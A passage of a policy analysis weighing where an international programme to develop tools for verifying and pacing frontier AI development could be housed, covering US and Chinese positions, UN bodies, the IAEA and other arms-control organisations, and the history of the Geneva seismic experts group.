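Still, Trump had ridiculed warnings about AI before the UN General Assembly in September, and two months later he worried aloud that the technology "may be too super". His worry did not amount to support for slowing down. On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their substantial lead and that there was "no turning back", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump feels freer to approve these talks because he is confident the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, US consent could weaken as China catches up, so a host would benefit from getting American commitments in writing early.

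### Whether tool development counts as governance

Read literally, the US refusals do not rule out the programme. Kratsios objects to control, to regulators and to structures that constrain development, and a research organisation does not constrain anyone. But officials may judge the programme by its purpose, which is to make a slowdown possible, and the White House says that no slowdown is needed. A joint programme with its own staff, budget and test equipment would also go much further than exchanging practices, where each side describes what it does at home.

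The four pieces of work differ in how easily they would fit:

- Measuring automation is the nearest to what Bessent described. Two governments that compare their pre-release tests could include tests of how well a model does AI research. They would probably not share a company's internal records with each other.
- Verifying computing serves an American interest that has nothing to do with pacing. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and a tool that showed who was using which chips would help to enforce the rule. For the same reason, Beijing might see the tool as a device for policing export controls.
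- Verifying limits on research has no support in any of these US statements. It presupposes limits that Washington does not want, and it would give outsiders access to company code.
- Decision rules for a slowdown conflict directly with what Kratsios told the Security Council. Rules about which incidents to report would be much easier to accept, and the two governments need them anyway if their alert channel is to work.

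A sponsor in Washington would therefore do best to present the first phase as research into testing and incidents. But the employees asked for tools to pace frontier AI development, and an organisation that avoids that subject to keep its members happy could end up producing only testing standards. Its mandate could deal with this by naming the tools it is to develop and leaving any decision to use them to the member governments.

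### What China asks for

China's stated preference for a forum is almost the opposite of Washington's. At the Security Council meeting of 23 September, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to support the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and to give developing countries more of a say, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted a broadly agreed global framework soon, and he invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed. A year earlier, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu had already told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on AI governance, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

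It is less clear whether China would accept a slowdown. In Xinhua's account, Fu does not object to one. He says countries should give development and security equal weight, and each has the right to choose its own AI technology. He attacks exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. According to Elbalad's *الصين*, he warned in another Council debate against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers.

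These complaints suggest that Beijing's main objection would be to unequal terms. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would slow down only as far as its lead allows and would keep its export controls. To China, that would look like an agreement to stay behind. A slowdown that held back the leader more than the follower might be much more attractive to Beijing, and unacceptable to Washington for the same reason. The programme does not have to decide which country the terms should favour, but it must avoid building tools that favour one by accident. A measure based on chips alone, for example, would be a poor guide to the progress of a country that does more with fewer chips.

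China has also been more flexible in practice than in its speeches. It asks for the UN to be the main channel, but it agreed to a dialogue and an alert channel with the United States alone, so it seems to prefer a UN home rather than require one. Fu's speech also offers some support for the programme's easier tasks, since he asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation on risks from AI, including those that arise within the technology itself. But a joint programme would require more of China than talks do, because China would have to let foreigners test devices on its chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip rules, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the move. The meeting went ahead anyway, so the two governments can evidently keep AI safety talks separate from the chip dispute. That would be much harder in talks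 about verifying computing, because the chips would be the subject of the talks.

Given these positions, the United States would refuse a UN body with powers over AI development, and China would object to a group of US allies as an exclusive "small circle". A joint US-Chinese programme is the option closest to what both governments have actually done.

### France, Britain, the European Union and developing countries

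France held the Security Council's presidency in September and called the meeting on AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) reports that the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described the meeting as the first stage of an international regulatory effort that would take time but was irreversible. He also thought it naive to suppose governments knew about every incident.

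France would be a willing but awkward member. An irreversible first stage of regulation is the drift that Kratsios warned about, so if France welcomed the programme in those terms, the programme could lose its American members.

The EU has been more cautious. Tanner and colleagues report that Roberto Viola, its representative at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. A programme that measured how fast AI research was speeding up would supply part of that baseline. The EU has also moved closer to the US in some respects. It delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, and in June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

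Britain's statements at the Council are less clear about what it would accept. In September 2025 its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, predicted a flood of super-powerful AI and said the only way forward was "resilience". A government with that view might fund pacing tools, or it might conclude that pacing will not work.

Most other governments have neither frontier developers nor much computing power, and their priorities differ from those of the July signatories. In the six months before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access to AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones, so it is unclear how widely each kind shares this view. China has noticed this priority. In May 2026 Fu Cong,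 its UN ambassador, spoke about keeping AI governance up to date at a meeting of countries that cooperate on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026).

These governments put capacity first, but they might well support limits on the leading companies, provided the limits did not also keep their own countries behind. At the Council in September 2025, Algeria's foreign minister complained that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its data storage and processing capacity. In the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies "wielding such immense power", and Panama's wanted international rules for developing AI as well as for using it.

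A host with near-universal membership would probably have to offer poorer countries something, such as training, computing time or places on the research staff. This would take money and attention away from verification, which is already the most expensive part of the work. A programme run by two or three powerful governments could avoid the expense, but it would confirm the complaint from Sierra Leone. Poorer countries cannot stop such a programme, but they could later refuse to adopt its tools, and a developer might then choose one of those countries for an undeclared data centre.

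### Which US office could sponsor the programme

A US sponsor would have to fund the programme, represent the US government in it and persuade American developers to cooperate. No single office is well placed to do all three.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has the most relevant technical role. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and that in May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. So it already works with most of the companies whose help the programme needs. But Executive Order 14409 gives its parent agency only a consultative role, and Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the order's access framework will connect with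 CAISI's evaluations.

The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit, including the Netherlands, the home of ASML. Taiwan has endorsed the principles separately. In July, the department invited applications for three cooperative agreements, ranging from $1 million to $50 million. The $50 million upper limit is more than three times the $14.1 million that Baker and colleagues could find for verification hardware. The department plans a system that records where shipments of chips and minerals come from, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Pax Silica would be a natural place to develop chip tracing, but China is not a member and would have little reason to trust a system built on the partnership.

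Treasury has the strongest political position. Under the executive order, it leads the access framework with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, and it is to set up a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. Treasury Secretary Bessent is the lead US official on relations with China and created the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the programme began as an exchange of testing practice, it would start in his department. However, Treasury is not a research agency and would have to borrow experts.

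The Department of Energy could lend some. Its national laboratories have long experience with equipment for verifying nuclear agreements, and they know how to protect classified work. However, the department has no role in the executive order as Tanner and colleagues describe it, so it would need a new assignment from the White House to lead. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force might eventually outrank all of these offices. Before relying on it, the programme's backers should find out whether it can fund research and sign agreements with foreign governments, or only coordinate other departments.

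For a programme that includes China, the most workable combination is probably Treasury as the political sponsor, with CAISI and the Energy laboratories doing the technical work. The obvious weakness is that China would be developing verification tools with a department that is trying to limit China's computing. The Commerce Department issued the November restrictions on remote access to chips, but Mint reports that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote them.

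## Placing the programme in the United Nations

China would welcome placing the programme in the UN, and the United States would oppose it. But UN bodies have very different jobs, and a government that objects to one might tolerate another. Five could conceivably host the programme: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Secretariat, and a new body under the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote.

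### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly created both the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments. They write one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular themes.

The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research. That alone rules it out as a host, because most of the research the programme needs doesn't exist yet, and much of the evidence on automated AI research is in unpublished company records. The resolution gives the panel no laboratory, no budget for experiments and no right to ask companies for data. It also requires the panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". Members may explain what a slowdown would involve, for instance, but they may not advise governments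 to start one or to pay for the tools.

No more than two of the panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China can hold at most four seats between them, even though they dominate AI computing. This rule is sensible for a panel that needs the whole world's trust, but it would be a bad way to staff a technical programme, because most of the specialists work in those two countries.

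The panel would make a good reviewer, though. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts, so it could examine whether the programme's measure of automated research counts the right things. Governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing might trust its findings. The panel could also publish such a review between annual reports. It released a brief on capacity-building on 22 November 2026, according to allAfrica (2026), less than five months after presenting its first report. The panel is barred from making prescriptions, but its members still warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", as UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports.

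### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and other participants share what they have learned, and two co-chairs write a summary. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants at the first meeting, in July 2026. The Dialogue could not host the programme, because a two-day meeting can't employ researchers or supervise them for the rest of the year.

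The Dialogue could still help the programme win political support. The second Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments decided to create the panel and the Dialogue. A government that wanted UN backing for pacing tools could propose them as one of the priorities. This would take very little effort, and the government would find out early who objects and why.

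Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. This limit became firmer during the negotiations. The third revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), from June, stated only that the resolution itself did not touch military AI. The fourth draft, circulated in July, extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

The limit does little harm for most subjects, but it would severely weaken verification of large-scale computing. The same chips can train civilian and military models, so a government could exempt a cluster from verification by declaring it military. Diplomats like to reuse agreed wording, so negotiators of a UN mandate for the programme should expect someone to propose this clause again.

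### The ITU's testing standards

The ITU is a specialised agency of the UN with its own member states and budget. It writes technical standards for telecommunications and, increasingly, for AI. These standards are voluntary unless a government makes them law.

In March 2025, the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its promoters describe as the world's first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the standard's backers are now turning it into a testing system, which they call global public infrastructure. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, so laboratories in Beijing and London that use the same one can test a model and compare their results.

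Common methods of this kind would help measure automation, but verification would require much more. A model's poor score at AI research does not show whether the developer uses a stronger model internally, or how many chips it used for training. To find out, a verifier would need to see the company's records and data centres, and the ITU has no right of access to either. The ITU is also a poor fit because companies help write its standards, which it then publishes, whereas the programme would have to keep part of each test secret from the companies it measures.

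One of two new ITU focus groups, launched in July 2026, works on verifying the identity of AI agents. This means establishing which agent someone is dealing with, which matters for online payments and fraud. It is a different problem from checking whether the agent's developer is complying with an international agreement.

Chinese institutions have put more effort into this work than Western ones. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the work on evaluation, and Chinese experts lead the other new focus group, on robots and other AI with a physical body. Stokel-Walker quotes Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complaining that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. China's prominence would help bring Beijing into a programme at the ITU, but it would be a serious handicap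 in Washington because the administration's AI Action Plan already criticises Chinese influence over standards.

The ITU has some contact with frontier developers. In July it launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but none from the US or Chinese governments. The commission aims to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It is modelled on a broadband commission set up in 2010. After 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline. Attending such meetings commits an executive to very little, and certainly not to letting ITU staff read the company's experiment logs.

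The ITU would be more useful at the end of the work than at the beginning. Once the programme had a measurement that withstood hostile testing, the ITU could publish a standard containing the parts that need not be secret, and governments outside the programme could adopt it.

### The Secretariat, or a new body under the Assembly

The Secretariat, which works under the Secretary-General, already supports the panel and the Dialogue. In Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide that support "within existing resources and mandates", so the Secretariat received new work without new money. Its staff know how to organise meetings, negotiate texts and manage funds, but they do not test chips or look for flaws in them, so the programme would have to recruit almost all of its technical staff from outside.

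The Secretariat's main advantage is that a Secretary-General can start a project without waiting for the General Assembly. António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and by the following year governments had agreed to set up the panel. His successor could appoint a similar group to plan the programme and pay for it with donations. This would be the fastest UN route but also the weakest, because a later Secretary-General could drop the project and member states, having never voted for it, would not be obliged to help.

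The Assembly can create a permanent body as a subsidiary organ under the UN Charter. One example is UNICEF, the children's fund, which has its own executive board and relies on voluntary contributions. A similar organ for pacing AI could have a small board with seats for the United States and China, a specialist staff, and a mandate without the military exclusion. This is the only one of the five options that governments could design specifically for the programme.

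The General Assembly could later redesign the organ. The founders might allow it to develop tools but never to use them, but a later Assembly could vote to change that, and the United States would have one vote in 193 and no veto. This makes it hard to answer the American fear that dialogue will drift towards governance, because the majority that wants global rules would control the organisation that had built the means of enforcing them. A treaty that could not be amended without US consent would be much safer for the United States.

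### How the Assembly would adopt it and pay for it

Any member state can table a resolution at any time. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who helped secure the panel and the Dialogue while advising Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the United States itself produced the Assembly's first resolution on AI and that China followed. Norway and Finland might be natural sponsors for this programme. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed the two countries' call to control frontier AI models.

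The sponsors of a UN General Assembly resolution circulate a draft, negotiate revisions, and then seek consensus or a vote. Under the Charter, most resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, while important questions, including the budget, need two-thirds. The Assembly adopted the terms for the panel and the Dialogue without a vote. It could put the programme to a vote, and supporters could probably win without the United States. But the programme would then have to measure American companies after the US government had voted against creating it. Winning the vote over US opposition would therefore be worth very little, and the sponsors need the United States at least to acquiesce.

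If a resolution would cost money, the Secretariat estimates how much, and the Assembly's budget committee considers the estimate before the vote. There are two kinds of funding:

- **Regular funding** comes from compulsory contributions, which the Assembly divides among all members. The United States has the largest share. Regular money should be dependable, but every member has a say in how the UN spends it, and US cuts have hit the organisation hard, as Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports.
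- **Voluntary funding** comes from whoever wants to give. It can arrive sooner and in larger amounts, and donors can reserve it for one purpose. They can also stop giving, which allows the largest donors to influence the work.

Devices, test clusters and skilled attackers would cost far more than all 193 members are likely to approve, so a UN programme would have to rely on voluntary contributions from a few rich governments. Resolution 79/325 also invites companies and foundations to contribute to the panel and the Dialogue, as long as they do so publicly. Disclosing contributions would not be enough for the programme, because a frontier developer that paid for a measurement of its own research would have an interest in the result.

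Under the Charter, the Secretary-General appoints UN staff, choosing mainly for ability but also recruiting from as many countries as possible. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The panel's members were appointed through a slower procedure, which should not be used to hire engineers. The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 candidates, and the Assembly then appointed them.

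Expanding the panel or the Dialogue would take longer to begin than creating something new. Under Resolution 79/325, the Assembly may reconsider their terms at its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. Oweke calls this the only time both can be reviewed. He thinks the review could give them more power to work on norms and principles, though they would still be far from able to build hardware.

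### Twenty-one months from agreement to first report

The panel's own history gives a realistic idea of the UN's speed:

- **September 2024:** Member states agree to create the panel and the Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.
- **June and July 2025:** Negotiators reach the third and fourth revised drafts of the terms.
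- **August 2025:** The Assembly adopts the terms.
- **February 2026:** Guterres announces at a summit in India that the panel has its 40 members, UN India reports.
- **July 2026:** The panel presents its first report at the first Dialogue.

Governments agreed on a four-page text for the panel 11 months after agreeing to it in principle, and its first report took more than 21 months from that same starting point. At this pace, a programme agreed in principle in January 2027 would produce its first work in about October 2028. Gan's full-speed scenario takes 18 months from start to finish. That scenario may well be too fast, but the panel was much easier to set up than the programme would be. It needed no premises, secure computers or full-time engineers, and it only had to review other people's research.

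Agreeing the panel's terms took more than half of the time. Once the panel had members, it produced a report in less than five months, so UN work isn't slow at every stage. A short resolution with determined sponsors might pass faster than the panel's terms did. But negotiations can take much longer if the major powers disagree. Shortly before a UN summit on AI safety in November 2026, governments negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva only extended their talks to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

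### Legitimacy, secrets and access

The main reason to accept these delays is that no other organisation can claim to speak for everyone. According to allAfrica, Guterres says this gives the UN the legitimacy to lead, and that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. This legitimacy also has some practical value, because countries that helped to choose the tools are less likely to shelter an undeclared data centre. Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the Assembly until September, told the ITU's summit in July that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", but also that "We would never be able to build this again", which is a good argument for using the organisation that already exists.

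The UN also has a legal identity, offices, payroll systems and immunities that a new organisation would have to acquire. Under a 1946 convention, courts cannot hear cases against the UN unless it waives its immunity, and police may not search its premises or seize its files. This protection would be useful to a verification programme, because no government could use its own courts to obtain a rival's data.

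The same immunity also has a drawback for companies. If UN staff leaked a company's unpublished training method, the company could not sue the UN in an ordinary court and would probably have to settle for arbitration. Immunity also doesn't protect files from hackers, or from an employee who passes them to his government. The Secretariat recruits from all over the world and has no system of security clearances comparable to those of the US national laboratories. It could build a small, well-guarded unit, but this secrecy would be hard to defend because the UN's legitimacy comes from its universal membership, and member states would ask why most of them could not see what the unit was doing.

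None of the five bodies has a right to enter a laboratory or examine an unreleased model, and developers have shown little interest in offering such access. Oweke complains that technology companies call on governments to unite on AI safety but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. He expects them to take the UN more seriously now, but doubts that recent calls for slower development will change anything material there in the short run. He describes persuading Washington to invest political capital in the UN as "an extremely uphill task".

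Others would give the UN a narrower job. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks governments should handle what they can nationally and the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. Her example is detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that each country doesn't have to build its own system. Nighat Dad, whom Stokel-Walker introduces as a former member of the panel, thinks that only a few AI companies and their home governments can slow development, but that the UN can protect everyone else's interests.

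Schüür's test is a good way to divide up the programme. Incidents can start in any country, so common rules for reporting them benefit from near-universal membership, and those rules would require few secrets. Wide membership helps much less with measuring automated research, because a few companies in two countries hold nearly all the evidence. Verifying computing falls in between, because most governments will eventually have to trust the verification devices, but very few can help to build them, and every extra participant could leak secrets. The UN could therefore run the incident work and review the other tools once they exist, while a smaller organisation develops them.

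### Guterres's call for a risk framework

On 23 November 2026, at the end of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year". Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes his speech, in which he said the framework should have "independent and credible oversight". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot yet do these things. He also told reporters that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which is close to a definition of pacing.

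His officials described something more modest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems, Global Issues reports. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, and said he was not proposing a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). On this description, the framework would describe a good national testing system for governments. It might settle some definitions that the programme could use, but it would not develop a sensor or check what a frontier developer is doing. Washington might tolerate it for that reason, although "independent oversight" will attract suspicion until somebody says who would do the overseeing. One year is also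 ambitious for a subject this contentious, given that settling the panel's terms took 11 months.

The summit's hosts issued a call to action urging more investment in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit was not meant to produce a negotiated text. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She wants small states to have a "kill switch" that could cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and would make it a condition of buying them. This would give a country control over the models it uses but would not affect how fast companies develop new ones.

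The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been silent so far. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the UN also expected Chinese experts, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from either government. The call to action also contained no firm pledges of money. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity-building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration names no donors. His proposal suggests that most members would want a UN programme to spend its money on capacity-building.

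### An unknown successor

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. He will urge his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. By 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The General Assembly then appoints the candidate. In the tenth informal poll, Business Standard reports, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. The permanent members are divided on AI, among other subjects.

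The next Secretary-General's views on AI are therefore unknown. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported in September that one candidate had called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons. A Secretary-General who held that view would be a strong advocate for the programme but might also alarm the US government. Candidates need to avoid an American veto, so they have good reason to speak cautiously until the Security Council has voted.

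If no new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January, the UN may have an acting head or, formally, none. According to Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres*, the Assembly and the Council could continue to work, but Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, expects restrictions on key appointments and on adopting the budget. Sponsors could still negotiate a resolution during a vacancy, but they would have trouble finding anyone with the authority to appoint the programme's director.

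## Using the IAEA or another arms-control body

The UN's own bodies are badly equipped for verification, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does it routinely. Its inspectors check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" may want this agency to take on AI, or want governments to found a new one modelled on it. Using the existing agency might save time because it already has members, inspectors and money, but it could not legally accept most of the programme unless its members rewrote its founding treaty.

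### What the IAEA may do

The IAEA Statute, a treaty governments agreed in 1956, allows the agency to support research into peaceful uses of atomic energy, set nuclear safety standards and apply safeguards, the accounting and inspections that show whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. All of the agency's functions concern atomic energy, and it has no general power to take up other dangerous technologies.

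The IAEA may apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask, so the United States and China could in theory sign an arrangement on AI and invite the agency's inspectors. But the same clause describes safeguards as a way to keep fissionable material, and the equipment and information that go with it, out of military use. An AI training run involves no fissionable material, and a member that objected could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

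The members could settle the question by amending the Statute. Any member can propose an amendment, which must circulate for at least 90 days. Two-thirds of those voting at the annual General Conference must approve it, and two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. The agency had 171 members at the end of 2019, so 114 would have to accept. The amendment would then bind every member, although one that refused to accept it could leave the agency. Few governments would risk a country leaving nuclear inspections over a dispute about AI. Members amended the Statute in 1963, 1973 and 1989, according to a note in the IAEA's printed edition, and each time they changed only the article on the agency's Board of Governors.

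The Board could act much faster, since it decides most questions by simple majority, but it can only carry out functions that are already in the Statute. It could ask the staff to study how AI threatens the security of reactors, but not to measure how much of a company's AI research is done by its models. The Board's membership would also be a poor fit for the programme, because some seats are reserved for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, which may not be the ones that make chips or train models.

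That leaves a voluntary side programme. The Board may accept voluntary contributions, but donors can only pay for work the agency is allowed to do. Some of that work overlaps with AI verification, because nuclear inspectors and AI inspectors both need enclosures that reveal tampering, secure links to remote sensors, and ways to check a site without seeing everything in it. The agency could share what it knows about these, perhaps through joint workshops, but the programme would still need a host.

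Even an amended Statute would not give inspectors access to data centres, because the agency's inspections depend on agreements with states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, are among the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. These five have the lightest obligations to the IAEA, which inspects only the facilities they volunteer.

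Where an agreement does exist, it can give IAEA inspectors access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. The host government can send escorts, but they may not delay the inspectors. If inspectors find a violation, the Board reports it to the UN Security Council. A White House worried about drifting into global governance would probably not want even harmless research in an organisation with those powers. AI companies might be more favourable to the IAEA, since its staff have an explicit duty not to disclose industrial secrets.

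### Who builds the IAEA's tools

The IAEA's system for getting equipment is a better model for the programme than its legal powers. The agency acknowledges that it cannot afford to develop its inspectors' instruments alone, so it relies on member states for equipment, material and expertise, provided through Member State Support Programmes. The first of these began in 1977, and 24 were active in August 2024, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. Governments contribute money, open their facilities for training and field tests, and lend "cost-free experts", whose salaries they pay themselves. One recent result is a robot that moves across the surface of a storage pool and checks the spent nuclear fuel below.

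The American contribution to IAEA safeguards shows how a US office might fund pacing tools without joining anything new. It has its own funding programme and receives additional money from the State Department, the Department of Energy and the nuclear regulator, according to ISPO's *The U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards*. For all the agency's work, not just safeguards, IAEA (2020) reports a 2019 regular budget of €372.7 million and a further €130.2 million of spending from other sources. The safeguards department has also listed 26 development plans that need outside support, and in the same document the IAEA invites governments, foundations, nonprofits and companies to help.

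Much of the skill in developing verification equipment is in national laboratories, and the IAEA is largely their customer. A pacing programme could go straight to the same laboratories. It could also copy the arrangement, with a small central staff deciding what the inspectors would need and each government taking on part of the work. The main weakness is that support programmes involve no annual commitment, which makes them easy to join but means a government could stop paying halfway through the development of a sensor that takes three years to build.

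### The chemical-weapons and test-ban organisations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, regularly inspects private chemical plants, and its inspectors negotiate what they may see so that companies can protect their trade secrets. The programme could use that experience. However, its treaty covers toxic chemicals, so the organisation could reasonably study AI systems that help people design nerve agents, but not the automation of AI research. Extending the treaty to cover that would require an amendment, which any one member can block by voting against it.

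The test-ban organisation has an even narrower job. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because all 44 countries on a fixed list must ratify it first, as NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* explains. The United States and China have signed but not ratified. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission of 186 states, set up in November 1996, is preparing the treaty's verification system, according to CTBTO (2023). It has no mandate for anything else, and its members have good reason to avoid a new controversy while they wait for the treaty to enter into force.

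Neither organisation could host the programme, but the test-ban commission shows that governments will build and run a verification system without being bound by the treaty it serves. Its monitoring network has about 300 stations, according to the Norwegian research institute NORSAR (2025). Most of the design work for the seismic part of the network was finished before the commission existed.

### The seismologists who started 20 years early

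The design came from the Group of Scientific Experts, a committee of seismologists that governments created in Geneva in 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by a former member, recounts the group's history.

Governments had argued since the 1950s about whether they could detect an underground nuclear test. After a 1957 test in Nevada, US officials said instruments had detected it no further than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 when scientists protested. When experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958, the British proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, but nobody built it. Even with the network, some earthquakes would have looked like explosions and needed an inspection. The Soviets estimated 20 a year and the Americans 100.

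Expert meetings continued on and off until 1973. Two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, then concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. The Geneva disarmament conference (later called the Conference on Disarmament) set one up on 22 July 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the conference at the time, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

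The Group's mandate was to specify a global network of seismic stations, with links to carry their data and centres to analyse it. Governments did not ask it whether to ban nuclear tests or whether anyone had broken a ban. They appointed the experts, and the Group wrote its reports by consensus. Members of the conference could join, and other states could ask to. The first chairman was Swedish and the scientific secretary Norwegian. Console's attendance list omits the Soviet Union from the first session but includes it by the fourth. By its third report to the Conference on Disarmament, in 1984, the Group had experts from 30 states. Chinese experts were attending by 1986.

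### Three tests and a handover

The Group ran its first large test from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Stations measured basic features of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and sent them over the network that weather services already used to exchange data. Experimental centres then worked out where and when each event had happened. In its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the Group found that most of its procedures worked but some needed further development. The whole Group agreed on the full report to the Conference.

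Some delegations wanted the Group's future work to take account of the conference's agenda item on a test ban, because they saw the technical work and the ban as inseparable. Others replied that this was not a technical group's job. The Group recorded both positions in its 1986 progress report and continued its work. A pacing programme should expect the same argument, probably with China or the developing countries asking what the tools are for and the United States refusing to discuss it.

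The next test, from 22 April to 9 June 1991, was much more ambitious because stations also sent the full recordings of seismic waves. In its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the Group counted 34 participating countries and 60 stations. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the data separately and compared their results. A satellite link between Moscow and Washington, which started working a week into the test, helped them.

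The results were useful partly because so much went wrong:

- About 20% of the 65,000 reported signals arrived after the deadline, and the centres could not match more than half of them to any event.
- All four centres reported only about 40% of the events in the final lists.
- Final lists generally came out a day or two late, and a few came out more than two weeks late.
- About half the stations were in or around Europe, so the system picked up many quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America poorly.

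The Group also noted that it had not yet studied how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, even though identifying seismic events was part of its official title. It had spent fifteen years collecting and sharing data that each government could interpret for itself. The omission was a serious scientific gap, but it probably helped to keep the Group together, since no member had to accept the other members' verdict on what it had done.

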